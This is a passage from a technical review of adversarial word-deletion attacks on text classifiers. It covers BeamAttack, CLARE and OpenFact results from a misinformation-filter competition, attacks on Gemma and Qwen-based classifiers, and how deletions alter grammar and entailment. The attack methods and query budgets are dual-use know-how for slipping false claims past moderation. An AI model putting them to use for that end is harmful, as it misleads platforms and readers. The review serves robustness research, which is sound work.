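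Those stray deletions would interest an attacker most. If deleting a remark about the staff changes the predicted rating for value, the classifier has probably made a mistake. But the reward includes every flip, whether or not it is a mistake, so an attacker would have to add a term to the reward for preserving the label or the meaning.

### Ranking words with LIME

Leave-one-out importance misses the effect of two words when either one is enough to support the prediction. Suppose a review contains both "superb" and "brilliant", and the victim gives the positive class a score of 0.9 if at least one is present and 0.2 if both are missing. Removing either word alone doesn't change the score, so each has an importance of 0, although removing both flips the decision.

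LIME, a method that Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, developed to explain individual predictions, can detect such pairs because it removes words in groups. It represents a text by a list of ones and zeros that records which of its words are present. It then draws many random subsets of the words and obtains the victim's score for each one. Finally, it fits a simple linear model g, which gives each word a weight, by minimising

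the sum over all samples of π(z) × (f(z) − g(z))²,

where f(z) is the victim's score for the shortened text z. The factor π(z) = exp(−D(x, z)²/σ²) gives more influence to samples that are close to the original text x. Here D is a distance between texts, and σ sets how quickly the influence fades. The weights in g then rank the words.

In the example, the score is 0.9 for the three versions that keep at least one of the two words and 0.2 for the version that keeps neither. A linear model with a constant term that counts all four versions equally gives "superb" and "brilliant" a weight of 0.35 each, so both rise in the ranking. LIME would give the version with neither word less influence because it is further from the original, so the weights would be smaller but still above 0.

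Ribeiro and colleagues applied LIME to a classifier that distinguished newsgroup messages about Christianity from those about atheism with 94% accuracy. They found that it relied partly on the word "Posting", which has no connection with either subject. The word appeared in 22% of the training messages, and 99% of those were in the atheism class. It is a good target for a deletion attack because a reader would lose almost nothing without it.

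LIME gives high weights to real evidence in the same way. ELI5's documentation on *black box text classifiers*, which covers a tool based on LIME, checks an explanation by deleting the highlighted words from a message, including "kidney", "stones", "medication" and "pain". The classifier then rated a Christian newsgroup as more likely than a medical one, by 0.414 to 0.376. Without those words, a person might no longer recognise the message as medical either.

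LIME also needs many queries. Ribeiro and colleagues used 5,000 samples in one of their timing tests. Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues used software with the same default but cut the number to 500, which meant 4,500 fewer queries per text, and saw little harm except perhaps for longer texts. Even 500 queries is about ten times as many as leave-one-out importance needs for a 47-word text.

Because the samples are random, two runs can rank the words differently. *Why Should You Trust My Explanation?* (2019) warns against overlooking this uncertainty, but Ribeiro and colleagues consider their method fairly robust to sampling noise. A wrong ranking matters less to an attacker than to someone who wants an explanation, since the attacker can test each deletion on the victim. Fazla and colleagues got mixed results with LIME and chose it for only 3 of their 15 combinations of task and victim.

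### BeamAttack with deletion

The original version of this attack, *BeamAttack* (Zhu, Zhao and Wu, 2023), only substitutes words. It skips stop words and accepts a replacement only if it has the same part of speech as the original word and the text remains similar enough by an automatic score. Fazla and colleagues added deletion and LIME for a 2024 competition on attacking misinformation classifiers. They describe no such filters in their version, but suggest similar ones as future improvements.

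The extended attack works as follows:

1. It scores every word by masking or by LIME and sorts the words from most to least important.
2. For the first word, it obtains the b likeliest replacements from RoBERTa, a masked language model (one trained to predict hidden words from their context). It can also keep the word or remove it.
3. The victim scores each resulting text, and the attack keeps the k texts that give the original class the lowest probability.
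4. It moves on to the next word and repeats the process for each of these k texts, until at least h texts have flipped the decision.
5. BLEURT, a trained model that scores how close in meaning two texts are, compares the successful texts with the original, and the attack returns the closest one.

Here k is the beam size and b is the branching factor. Zhu and colleagues note that beam search becomes greedy search when k = 1. Fazla and colleagues used beam sizes from 10 to 60 and branching factors from 10 to 80, and usually asked for 10 successful texts. At the largest settings, a single step can take 60 × 80 = 4,800 queries.

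In an example round with invented numbers, the victim classifier labels "The council quietly approved the new budget" not credible with a probability of 0.82, and the attack succeeds if that probability falls below 0.50. The values of k, b and h are all 2. Scoring the seven words takes eight queries and ranks "quietly" first and "approved" second.

For "quietly", RoBERTa proposes "unanimously", which lowers the probability to 0.66, and "finally", which lowers it to 0.64. Removing the word lowers it to 0.58, and keeping it leaves 0.82. The beam has room for two texts, so the attack retains the one without "quietly" and the one with "finally". It then applies the same options to "approved":

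| Text in the beam | "passed" | "rejected" | Keep "approved" | Remove "approved" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The council approved the new budget | 0.52 | 0.41 | 0.58 | 0.47 |
| The council finally approved the new budget | 0.55 | 0.49 | 0.64 | 0.56 |

The two lowest probabilities are 0.41 and 0.47, and both are successes, so the search ends after 17 queries. The attack then uses BLEURT scores to choose between "The council rejected the new budget", which reverses the claim, and "The council the new budget", which has no verb. If the scores are 0.6 and 0.5, the attack returns the first. The best text for a reader is "The council passed the new budget", but it missed the threshold by 0.02 and so was not in the final comparison.

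This design selects texts at each step using only the victim classifier's score and considers similarity of meaning only at the end. RoBERTa proposes words that fit the gap, but it plays no part in deletions. Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues acknowledge that removing a word can therefore produce ungrammatical or nonsensical sentences.

Despite its notation, the importance score comes from masking each word, and deleting the word can have a different effect, as the "British" example showed. The victim later scores each actual deletion, so a poor ranking doesn't make the attack mistake a failed deletion for a success. But a poor ranking can waste queries on the wrong words, and the search may end before it reaches a word whose deletion would have worked.

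The pseudocode leaves some doubt about how the attack handles deletion. In both the 2024 and 2025 versions, it contains only replacements, with no step for removing or keeping a word. The 2024 version also adds the LIME score to the masking score, while the text presents them as alternatives. According to the text, deletion is available at every step, but it is unclear whether it is one of the b options or in addition to them.

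### Merging two words into one

An attack can also shorten a text without a separate deletion step. In *Contextualized Perturbation for Textual Adversarial Attack*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2020; not the Li of the hotel-review experiment) built an attack called CLARE, which can replace a word, insert one or merge two neighbouring words. To merge two words, CLARE replaces both with a single mask, which a masked language model fills with one word. If that word is one of the original two, the merge deletes the other, as when "New York" becomes "York".

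In a news item about "the government's cybersecurity chief", the candidates for merging the last two words included "chief", "consultant" and "secretary". Choosing "chief" deletes "cybersecurity" and leaves a vaguer but grammatical description, while "consultant" also shortens the text by one word but changes the man's stated job.

CLARE checks a merge more strictly than BeamAttack checks a deletion. The new word must be likely enough in its context, and the whole text must stay similar enough to the original. The attack then chooses the remaining candidate that most reduces the victim's probability for the correct class. Li, Zhang and colleagues also restrict merging to noun phrases because this produces more grammatical results. About 31% of the merges joined an adjective and a noun, and 12% joined a noun and a determiner such as "the".

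CLARE also ranks positions by the effect of actual changes rather than by masking. It tries the possible changes at each position, keeps the most damaging one, and applies these changes in order of their measured effect until the label flips. With replacement as its only operation, CLARE succeeded on 66.7% of news items, compared with 63.4% for BERT-Attack, which chooses positions by masking. Li, Zhang and colleagues attribute the gain to taking the new word into account when choosing the position. A pure deletion attack can do the equivalent by removing each word during scoring instead of masking it, which takes the same number of queries.

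CLARE scores every change on the original text, so its ranking does not reflect cases where two changes partly cancel each other out or one makes the other unnecessary. BeamAttack scores each new change on a text that already contains the earlier ones, which requires many more queries.

CLARE succeeded on 47.2% of the news items with merging alone, compared with 79.1% with all three operations. Part of the gap is due to merging being restricted to noun phrases. The 47.2% also includes merges that brought in a new word, such as "consultant", so it is not a success rate for deletion.

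## How well do attacks with deletion work, and how much is due to deletion?

BeamAttack, which can delete words as well as replace them, changed the victim classifier's decision on 97% of the texts in a 2024 competition. The published results include no run without deletion, so they don't show how much of this was due to deletion. In other studies, removing words alone has fooled classifiers, but these were mostly older classifiers, and there is little evidence yet about language models.

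### The BODEGA score

An attacker can easily change a decision by rewriting the whole text, so a success rate means little unless we also know how much the text changed. Przybyła, Shvets and Saggion (2024), in *Verifying the robustness of automatic credibility assessment*, combined both in the BODEGA score. For an original text x and an altered text x*, it is

BODEGA(x, x*) = Con(x, x*) × Sem(x, x*) × Char(x, x*).

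Con, the confusion score, is 1 if the victim assigns the two texts to different classes and 0 otherwise. Sem is the BLEURT estimate of how close they are in meaning, limited to the range from 0 to 1. Char measures how similar they are as strings of characters:

Char(x, x*) = 1 − lev(x, x*) / max(|x|, |x*|).

Here |x| is the length of x in characters, and lev is the Levenshtein distance, the smallest number of single-character insertions, removals and replacements needed to turn one text into the other.

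"The vaccine does not cause infertility" has 38 characters. Deleting "not" and a space removes 4 of them, so Char is 1 − 4/38, or 0.89. If the decision changes and BLEURT gives the pair 0.80 (an invented figure), the BODEGA score is 0.72. Deleting the same word from an article of 2,000 characters would lower Char by only 0.002. Char therefore depends on the deleted word's length relative to the text, not on what the word contributes to the meaning.

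The overall BODEGA score is the average over all the texts, with each failed attack counting as 0. The separate averages for Sem and Char include only the successful attacks, so an attack that rarely works can still score high on both. *Overview of the CLEF-2024 CheckThat! Lab Task 6* (Przybyła, Wu and colleagues, 2024) describes a competition in which one team replaced letters with similar-looking characters. The team's attack on one propaganda classifier averaged 0.89 for Sem and 0.97 for Char, but it succeeded on only 31% of the texts, so its BODEGA score was 0.26.

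### Five tasks and three victims

In the competition, part of the CheckThat! 2024 evaluation campaign, six teams attacked binary classifiers for five kinds of misinformation.

| Task | What the classifier decides | Texts attacked | Average words |
|---|---|---|---|
| Partisan news | Whether an article comes from a strongly partisan source | 400 | 314 |
| Propaganda | Whether a sentence uses a propaganda technique | 416 | 22 |
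| Fact checking | Whether Wikipedia evidence supports or refutes a claim | 405 | 47 |
| Rumours | Whether a Twitter thread starts from an unreliable source | 415 | 146 |
| COVID-19 | Whether a tweet supports a known false claim | 595 | 43 |

Each task had three victim classifiers. The first was a BiLSTM, a small network that reads the text in both directions and learns only from the task's own training data. The second was BERT, which had already been trained on a large body of general text. The third was RoBERTa, a later relative of BERT, which the organisers trained to resist attacks. They first trained it on the task, then attacked its training texts with BERT-ATTACK, which replaces words with ones BERT suggests, and trained it again with the successful attacks included. Those attacks contained replaced words but no deletions.

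The teams could see the scores of the classifiers they attacked and send as many queries as they liked. Any change of decision counted as a success, even if the original decision was wrong. This matters most for propaganda, where Przybyła and colleagues measured F-scores of only 0.49 for the BiLSTM and 0.64 for BERT in the BODEGA paper. (The F-score combines missed cases and false alarms, and a perfect classifier scores 1.) Some of the successful attacks on propaganda classifiers probably corrected a mistake, which doesn't help someone trying to get propaganda past a filter.

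### BeamAttack's results

BeamAttack came second, with an average BODEGA score of 0.707. OpenFact won with 0.746, and the third-placed team was far behind at 0.486. BERT-ATTACK, which the organisers included for comparison, scored 0.426. The table shows three of the tasks with RoBERTa as the victim.

| Task | Attack | Success | Meaning (BLEURT) | Characters | BODEGA | Queries per text |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
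| Fact checking | BERT-ATTACK | 0.79 | 0.73 | 0.96 | 0.56 | 164 |
| Fact checking | BeamAttack | 1.00 | 0.84 | 0.97 | 0.82 | 499 |
| Fact checking | OpenFact | 1.00 | 0.82 | 0.97 | 0.80 | Not published |
| Propaganda | BERT-ATTACK | 0.32 | 0.69 | 0.91 | 0.20 | 118 |
| Propaganda | BeamAttack | 0.97 | 0.55 | 0.79 | 0.45 | 10,287 |
| Propaganda | OpenFact | 0.93 | 0.75 | 0.87 | 0.62 | Not published |
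| Partisan news | BERT-ATTACK | 0.67 | 0.60 | 0.95 | 0.38 | 1,782 |
| Partisan news | BeamAttack | 1.00 | 0.72 | 0.91 | 0.67 | 4,597 |
| Partisan news | OpenFact | 0.99 | 0.86 | 0.97 | 0.83 | Not published |

BeamAttack almost always changed RoBERTa's decision, but on propaganda it had to alter the sentences heavily. The sentences' short length explains only part of this, because Fazla and colleagues report that the same attack on BERT kept the scores for meaning and characters at 0.77 and 0.89. Training RoBERTa on altered texts seems to have made it harder to fool with small changes, but not much harder to fool when larger changes were allowed.

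In fact checking, by contrast, RoBERTa needed the fewest queries, although it was meant to be the hardest classifier to attack. It took 499 queries per text, compared with 1,391 for BERT and 1,549 for the BiLSTM, and in a trial with a smaller search, 112 were enough. One reason may be that a single word often decides whether a claim is true, so some of these attacks may have changed the correct label as well as the classifier's prediction. Human judges later found that most of the fact-checking texts from BeamAttack no longer meant the same as the originals.

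Across all tasks and victims, BeamAttack needed 499 to 15,458 queries per text, with the highest number for rumours against RoBERTa. A real platform would probably block someone who submitted so many versions of a post. Przybyła, McGill and Saggion (2024), in *Attacking Misinformation Detection Using Adversarial Examples Generated by Language Models*, put the number of posts that platforms accept from one user at 10 to 100 a day, and generally allowed attackers 50 queries. With that limit, BeamAttack would have two queries left for the attack itself after ranking the words of an average fact-checking text by masking, and it could not finish ranking those of an average news article.

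Their own attack, TREPAT, asks a language model to rephrase parts of the text, splits each rephrasing into small changes and tries different combinations of them. It did better than the older attacks under the limit, especially on news articles. TREPAT discards any change that only deletes words. Such changes often arise when the language model has moved a phrase within the sentence, and deleting it from the old place without adding it to the new one loses part of the meaning. TREPAT can still shorten a text by replacing several words with fewer, for example by changing "is resulting in" to "has caused".

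### What deletion added to BeamAttack

BeamAttack did much better than BERT-ATTACK, but several differences other than deletion could each explain part of the gain. BeamAttack also uses beam search, takes its replacements from a different language model and, when several texts succeed, picks the one closest to the original. It sent about 2 to 87 times as many queries, depending on the task and the victim classifier.

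Researchers usually separate such effects with an ablation, which removes one component of a system and measures the change in performance. Fazla and colleagues list deletion among their contributions and say they examine its effect on success rates, but their ablations vary only the word-ranking method, the beam size, the number of replacements per word and the number of successful texts to collect.

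Some of these settings made a large difference. On rumours with BERT as the victim, the attack succeeded on 90% of the texts when it ranked words by masking and on 70% when it used LIME. On 30 propaganda sentences, raising both the beam size and the number of replacements from 10 to 100 increased success from 93% to 100% and the BODEGA score from 0.44 to 0.55, but also increased the number of queries per text from 531 to 16,500. None of the runs switched deletion off. Measuring deletion's contribution would require attacking the same texts with and without it, ideally with the same number of queries.

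They don't report how many of their successful texts contained a deletion either, but their analysis of parts of speech gives a rough clue. They labelled each word as a noun, verb and so on, and compared the sequences of labels before and after the attack. They kept only single-word changes that left the sequence the same length, because they suspected that any difference in length came from errors by the labelling software. Deleting a word normally shortens the sequence by one label, so this rule excludes ordinary deletions.

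The rule kept 2,130 texts, or 90.48% of the single-word changes, and excluded about 224. If Fazla and colleagues counted deletions as single-word changes, at most about 1 in 10 of the successful single-word attacks was an ordinary deletion. The share is probably lower, because some of the 224 were replacements. In one example, the attack replaced a web address with a full stop, which removed five labels at once. Deletions may be more common in texts with several changes, which made up most of the 6,503 successes.

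Two other figures in the paper need correcting. The abstract gives a success rate of over 99%, but 6,503 successes are 97.16% of the attacked texts. The discussion gives the average length of a news article as 1,972 words, but the paper's table gives 314 words and 1,972 characters. The attack changed an average of 4.8% of the words in these articles, which is about 15 words rather than the about 95 implied by the wrong length.

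OpenFact succeeded about as often with little or no deletion. *OpenFact at CheckThat! 2024* (Lewoniewski, Stolarski and colleagues, 2024) describes an attack that tries every candidate replacement for every word and makes the most damaging change. If that fails, it replaces two words, then three, and so on up to seven, with a genetic algorithm as a backup. For propaganda, fact checking and COVID-19, the team also used CLARE, whose merges sometimes delete a word. For partisan news, Przybyła and colleagues' overview of the competition mentions only methods that replace words.

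On partisan news, OpenFact succeeded on 97% to 100% of the texts, depending on the victim. It also changed them less than BeamAttack did when the victim was BERT or RoBERTa. An attack therefore doesn't need deletion to fool these classifiers almost every time, though deletion could still have helped BeamAttack, whose search works differently. Replacing a word can also amount to deleting it, because OpenFact allows punctuation marks as replacements in its last round. For example, changing "The council quietly approved the budget" to "The council, approved the budget" removes the adverb.

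### Removing words by part of speech

Samadi and Sullivan (2024), in *Evaluating Text Classification Robustness to Part-of-Speech Adversarial Examples*, studied attacks that remove words without replacing them. They attacked a CNN (a network that detects short local patterns) that classified film, product and business reviews as positive or negative.

They began by making 100 copies of each of 990 IMDB film reviews and removing ten random words from each copy. Of the 99,000 copies, 12,873 (13%) fooled the classifier. Of those successful copies, 81.7% had lost at least one noun and 77.5% at least one verb. They concluded that the classifier was most vulnerable to the loss of nouns and verbs.

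These percentages don't support that conclusion, because nouns and verbs are common. If one word in six were a noun, about 84% of random sets of ten words would include at least one noun, whether or not the removal fooled the classifier. Samadi and Sullivan would have needed to compare the successful removals with the unsuccessful ones.

For the main attack, they trained a second network to predict whether a removal would fool the classifier, given the original and altered reviews. They then took 100 reviews, made 100 altered versions of each by randomly removing nouns, verbs and adjectives, and kept the 100 altered reviews that the network rated most likely to fool the classifier. The table shows the percentage of these that the classifier still labelled correctly.

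| Words removed | IMDB | Amazon | Yelp |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 97 | 91 | 92 |
| 1% | 54 | 85 | 81 |
| 5% | 73 | 70 | 55 |
| 10% | 62 | 58 | 18 |
| 15% | 61 | 43 | 15 |

On Amazon and Yelp reviews, accuracy fell steadily as more words were deleted. On IMDB, accuracy fell most when 1% of the words were deleted, which is hard to explain except by chance or by the way the study selected its examples. The figures describe the best 100 of 10,000 attempts, and many of these could be versions of the same few reviews. They therefore show how much selected deletions can mislead the classifier, not how often deleting 1% or 15% of a typical review would mislead it.

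The study also replaced each removed word with a placeholder to limit the disruption to the text, so it tested masking rather than true deletion. Samadi and Sullivan did not ask people whether the altered reviews still deserved their labels, so some of the fall to 15% accuracy on Yelp could have come from removing the evidence for the label rather than from mistakes by the classifier.

### Language models as victims

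All the classifiers discussed so far are small and old by current standards. For the BODEGA paper, Przybyła and colleagues also tested the 2-billion and 7-billion-parameter versions of Gemma, a language model Google released in 2024. They trained both as classifiers for four of the tasks and attacked them with eight methods, none of which has a word-deletion step.

They report that attacks on Gemma were up to 27% more successful than attacks on BERT. This figure comes from fact checking in the targeted setting, where the attacker starts with a text that the classifier has correctly labelled as not credible and tries to get it accepted. The best BODEGA score there was 0.52 against the larger Gemma and 0.41 against BERT, where a higher score means a more vulnerable classifier. The other results are more mixed.

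| Task | BERT, any change | Gemma 7B, any change | BERT, targeted | Gemma 7B, targeted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Partisan news | 0.60 | 0.45 | 0.57 | 0.31 |
| Propaganda | 0.50 | 0.44 | 0.50 | 0.53 |
| Fact checking | 0.53 | 0.58 | 0.41 | 0.52 |
| Rumours | 0.20 | 0.21 | 0.39 | 0.44 |

Gemma was much harder to attack on partisan news and easier to attack on fact checking, and the other differences were small. The table shows that larger models are not always safer, but it doesn't support a rule that they are less safe.

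Newer models also vary in how they react to small edits not chosen to fool them. In *FLUKE* (2025), changes to spelling altered the results of sentiment analysis 4% of the time for BERT, 6% for Claude 3.5 and 0% for GPT-5. For changes to punctuation, the rates were 1%, 3% and 1%. *Selecting Open-Weight Language Models for Zero-Shot Intent Classification* (2026) tested models that sort users' requests without training on the task. Removing punctuation made almost no difference, while typos lowered some models' accuracy by as much as 26 percentage points. Neither set of figures covers missing words, and an attacker who searches for the worst edit would do more damage than a random edit would.

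*J-Miner* (2026) provides more direct evidence, because it deleted whole words and left the remaining text unchanged. It attacked six two-class classifiers built on Qwen3.5-0.8B, a small language model. Its method extracts simple rules from a classifier's internal workings, identifies the words behind a decision, and predicts whether deleting them will raise or lower the margin, which is the logit of one class minus that of the other. The paper compared these deletions with random deletions of the same number of words from the same texts.

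The margin moved in the predicted direction more often after the chosen deletions than after the random ones. The difference ranged from 6.7 to 21.5 percentage points across the six tasks and averaged 12.5, so it matters to these classifiers too which words are deleted. But any shift of more than a millionth counted, even if the classifier was far from changing its decision, so the result isn't an attack success rate. The deletions could also remove almost half of a text, which would rarely leave its meaning intact.

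Testing whether word deletion changes current models' decisions should not be difficult. *perturber* (2026), a tool for altering language model inputs, can already remove common stop words while keeping question words, negations and logical words. Keeping those words makes the right answer less likely to change, so a changed decision would more often be a real mistake by the model.

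## What does removing a word do to grammar and meaning?

Removing "small" from "A small dog barked" leaves a grammatical sentence that must be true if the original was. Removing "small" from "No small dog barked" also leaves a grammatical sentence, but it may be false even if the original was true. Whether a sentence stays grammatical depends mainly on the removed word's role in its clause, while the change in meaning also depends on words such as "no" and "every" elsewhere in the sentence.

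### Optional and required words

English speakers can leave out most adjectives and adverbs, and most adjuncts, which are phrases that add a time, place or manner. "The angry customer complained loudly on Tuesday" is still a sentence without "angry", "loudly" or "on Tuesday". Other words are required, such as the object in "The storm destroyed bridges", the noun after the preposition in "She relies on luck", and the main verb in "The train reached Leeds". Many articles are required too, such as the "a" in "He bought a car". Removing "the" from "The dogs are dangerous" leaves a grammatical sentence, but it is now about dogs in general.

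A word's part of speech doesn't determine whether the word is optional. "Cake" is a noun in both "She ate cake" and "She devoured cake", but only the first sentence is still grammatical without it.

A deletion can also leave behind a word that no longer fits. Filippova, Alfonseca and colleagues (2015), in *Sentence Compression by Deletion with LSTMs*, built a system that shortens news sentences by deleting words. It cut a sentence about "Gwyneth Paltrow, 41 and husband Chris Martin, 37" to "Gwyneth Paltrow are to separate". The plural "are" agreed with two people, and a system that only deletes can't change it to "is". Similarly, removing "honest" from "an honest man" leaves "an man".

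Handler, Dillon and O'Connor (2019), in *Human acceptability judgements for extractive sentence compression*, took sentences from web news and removed one randomly chosen word from each, along with any words that depended on it grammatically. When asked whether the original sentence could be cut down to the shortened one, crowdworkers answered no 64.2% of the time.

The answers varied greatly with the type of word removed. Workers accepted the removal of "both" or "either" before a pair 80.0% of the time, and of time expressions such as "tomorrow" 78.9% of the time. They accepted the removal of a linking verb, like "is" in "The soup is cold", 15.6% of the time, and of part of a fixed expression, such as "because of", 9.5% of the time.

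These figures measure only grammar, because workers were told to accept a sentence that sounded good even if its meaning had changed. Handler and colleagues also screened out workers who accepted clear errors, such as a missing object after a verb that requires one, so they assumed those rules rather than testing them. An attack that removes single words would probably make more sentences ungrammatical than their method did. For example, removing "coat" from "The man in the red coat left" with their method would also remove "in the red", whereas an attack might remove only "coat".

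Several deletions usually do more damage than one, but the damage doesn't just add up. If each deletion had an independent effect, a 36% acceptance rate for single random deletions would imply a rate of about 13% for pairs. *Evaluating Sentence Compression* (Napoles, Callison-Burch and Van Durme, 2011) lists this kind of independence among the often incorrect assumptions behind automatic scoring of shortened sentences. For example, removing either "of" or "Paris" from "The mayor of Paris resigned" breaks the sentence, but removing both leaves "The mayor resigned", which is fine.

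The small words a sentence can do without also vary by language. *Lost in Compression* (2026) examines software that deletes words to shorten the input to language models, and suggests that software trained on English learns to discard frequent function words. In Chinese, these include grammatical particles such as the passive marker "bei". "Ta bei da le" means that someone hit him, but deleting "bei" leaves "ta da le", which means that he hit someone.

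*Every Time I Hire a Linguist, Inference Costs Go Down* (2026) reviews earlier research, according to which content words carry the meaning and summarisers can safely discard function words. That works quite well for "the" and "of", but "no", "not" and "without" are also function words, and removing them can reverse the meaning of a sentence.

### When deletion makes a statement weaker

Natural logic is a way of working out what a sentence entails from its wording, without translating it into formal notation. One sentence entails another if the second must be true whenever the first is. In *An extended model of natural logic*, MacCartney and Manning (2009) write x ⊏ y when y covers everything x covers and more. All red cars are cars, but some cars aren't red, so red car ⊏ car. Deleting a modifier produces this relation by default.

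**An ordinary statement.** "A small dog barked" entails "A dog barked", but not the reverse, since the dog could have been large. The shortened statement is weaker, meaning it gives less information but can't be false if the original was true. Deleting adverbs or longer phrases has the same effect. *HELP* (2019), a dataset for testing this kind of reasoning, includes the step from "happily dancing" to "dancing", and *NeuralLog* (2021), an inference system, deletes whole relative clauses such as "who is beautiful".

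Negation can reverse the direction of entailment, so that deleting an adjective makes a statement stronger. Shortening "No small dog barked" to "No dog barked" produces a sentence that entails the original but does not follow from it. If a Great Dane barked and the small dogs kept quiet, the original is true and the shortened sentence is false. Similarly, if a vaccine causes only a sore arm, deleting "serious" from "The vaccine does not cause serious side effects" makes a true claim false, even though the "not" is still there.

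Deleting a word also makes a statement stronger when the word is in the restrictor of "every", which is the noun phrase that "every" applies to. In "Every small dog barked", the restrictor is "small dog", and deleting "small" extends the statement to large dogs as well. MacCartney and Manning (2008), in *Modeling Semantic Containment and Exclusion in Natural Language Inference*, describe the reverse step, adding "large" to a statement about every firm. Outside the restrictor, deletion has its ordinary weakening effect, so "Every dog barked loudly" entails "Every dog barked".

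Two reversals of entailment can cancel out, as in "Nobody can enter without a valid passport". Deleting "valid" broadens "valid passport" to "passport". "Without" reverses the direction of entailment, since anyone without a passport is also without a valid one, and "nobody" reverses it back. The original therefore entails "Nobody can enter without a passport", but the shortened sentence doesn't rule out entry with an expired passport.

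After some words, such as "most", neither the full sentence nor the shortened one entails the other. If there are three small dogs and ten large ones, and only the small ones bark, "Most small dogs barked" is true and "Most dogs barked" is false. If only the large ones bark, the first sentence is false and the second is true. *Can neural networks understand monotonicity reasoning?* (2019) puts "the" in the same group as "most", which fits the earlier example of deleting "French" from "The French dialogue is dreadful". Words such as "first" also block the inference. Lecture slides from Stanford (2014) note that "He is our first black President" does not entail "He is our first president".

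### Words that break the rule

Some words don't narrow a description the way "red" or "small" does. Deleting "not" reverses a statement, as in the vaccine example, so exactly one of the two versions is true. Deleting "former" doesn't produce an exact opposite, because nobody is both a student and a former student of the same school at the same time, but many people are neither. An alleged spy may or may not be a spy, so deleting "alleged" from "The alleged spy left the country" presents an accusation as a fact.

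"Fake" often works like "former". If a museum owns a fake Vermeer, deleting "fake" produces the false claim that it owns a Vermeer. But the effect depends on the noun. *Is analogy enough to draw novel adjective-noun inferences?* (2025) describes a dataset of 798 adjective-noun combinations, in which people rated on a five-point scale whether, for example, a fake crowd is still a crowd. Ratings for "fake crowd" ranged from yes to no, presumably because a crowd of paid extras is still a lot of people. Ordinary adjectives have exceptions too, such as "homemade" in "homemade cat", since a homemade cat is presumably not a cat.

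Phrases built around verbs vary even more. The table gives examples from MacCartney and Manning, who ignore changes in the remaining verb's form. An attack that only deletes words would leave "He escape" instead of "He escaped".

| Original | Shortened | How the two are related |
|---|---|---|
| He managed to escape | He escaped | Each entails the other |
| He was forced to sell | He sold | The original entails the shortened statement |
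| He was permitted to live | He lived | The shortened statement entails the original |
| He refused to fight | He fought | They can't both be true |
| He forgot to pay | He paid | Exactly one is true |
| He wanted to fly | He flew | Neither settles the other |

If an attack deletes several words, the relations between successive versions of the sentence combine. "We were not permitted to smoke" becomes "We did not smoke" when "permitted to" is deleted, and the original entails this weaker statement. Deleting "not" as well leaves "We smoked", which contradicts the original. Some combinations leave the overall relation undetermined, even when the relation at each step is known. When MacCartney and Manning chose relations at random, the relation between the first and last expressions became completely unknown after an average of only five steps. A series of ordinary modifier deletions is safer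 because, if each deletion weakens the statement, the final version still follows from the original.

These rules handle clear cases well but can't certify every text. MacCartney and Manning tested a system based on them on 183 short inference problems, which involved replacements and insertions as well as deletions. It answered 70% of the problems correctly, including 43 of the 44 about words like "every" and "most" and 12 of the 15 about adjectives. On a second test with longer, more natural texts, it was 59% accurate. *NatLogAttack* (2023), which attacks inference models with insertions and deletions based on natural logic, warns that its grammatical rules for adding adjectives and adverbs don't guarantee the intended label.

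### Why a lost date or name matters in fact checking

Entailment also shows which fact-checking labels a deletion can change. If the original claim entails the shortened one, a true claim stays true, but a false one may become true. If the shortened claim entails the original, a false claim stays false, but a true one may become false.

Removing a word can make a false claim true. "Marie Curie won the 1911 Nobel Prize in Physics" is false because her 1911 prize was for chemistry. Without "1911", the sentence is true because she won the physics prize in 1903, so a classifier should change its verdict. This makes deletion less useful to someone spreading misinformation, who wants a false claim to pass as true but stay false. Deleting the false detail may get the claim past the filter by making it true.

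A fact-checking classifier may also receive evidence along with the claim. The evidence "Curie won the 1911 Nobel Prize in Chemistry" refutes the false claim that she won that year's physics prize. Deleting "1911" from the evidence removes the contradiction, because she could have won the two prizes in different years. If the only labels are "supports" and "refutes", neither is then correct.

Deleting part of a name, or the title before it, can also change a sentence's meaning. *BenchIE* (2021), a benchmark for software that extracts facts from sentences, has annotators mark words that they could omit without damaging the meaning. Its guidelines count most adjectives as optional, but not "cold" in "the cold war". They also count "Prof." as optional in "Prof. Michael Jordan", although removing it can make readers think of a different person. "Prof. Michael Jordan won six NBA championships"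 is false of the computer scientist, but without "Prof." most readers would think of the basketball player and call the sentence true.

Dates and names usually matter less in sentiment analysis, where the label depends on the writer's opinion. If "1998" is deleted from "The 1998 remake is dreadful", a reader may not know which remake is meant but would still label the comment negative.

### Grammar, meaning and label can change separately

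The next table combines these effects, with the deleted word in bold.

| Still grammatical? | Same meaning? | Correct label | Sentiment example | Fact-checking example |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | Same | I think **that** the film is superb. | Paris is **located** in France. |
| Yes | No | Same | The **young** cast is superb. | Paris is a **large** city in France. |
| Yes | No | Changed | I would **never** watch it again. | Curie won the **1911** Nobel Prize in Physics. |
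| No | Yes | Same | The film **is** superb. | Curie won **a** Nobel Prize. |
| No | No | Same | The acting is superb and I loved the **music**. | Curie discovered polonium and **radium**. |
| No | No | Changed | **Nobody** liked this film. | **No** vaccine contains a microchip. |

Bad grammar is therefore a poor guide to whether the label is still correct. "The film superb" is ungrammatical but obviously positive, while "I would watch it again" is grammatical but has the wrong label. The last row is the hardest case for a grammar check. "Liked this film" lacks a subject and "Vaccine contains a microchip" lacks an article, but people often write reviews and headlines this way, so readers may not suspect that anything is missing.

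The table omits two of the eight possible combinations, those in which the meaning stays the same but the label changes. In these cases the truth of a claim or the opinion in a review stays the same too, so the label can change only in a task about the wording itself, such as the earlier example of detecting swearing.

### Sentence compression

Researchers have also spent decades on sentence compression, which often involves deleting words to shorten a sentence while keeping it readable and preserving its main content. Filippova and colleagues trained a neural network on about two million news sentences, each paired with a shortened version. The network goes through a sentence and marks each word to keep or delete.

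The network shortened 200 sentences, and three people rated each result from 1 to 5 for readability and informativeness, meaning how much of the important content survived. The basic version kept 39% of the original characters and scored 4.5 for readability and 3.8 for informativeness. Its readability was high even though it received no information about grammar beyond what it could learn from the examples. Two versions with added grammatical information were slightly less readable, at about 4.4.

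The lower informativeness score fits the examples, where grammatical compressions often lost something important. One sentence described a trooper who "prevented two women commuters from ending their lives", and the network reduced this to "Another woman trooper prevented two women commuters". Another began with Robert Levinson's name and attributed a claim about his work to an Associated Press report, but the network kept only "Robert Levinson was working for the CIA". Filippova and colleagues list this among the good compressions, which is fair for someone who wants the gist, but a fact checker would object that it turns a reported claim into a plain assertion.

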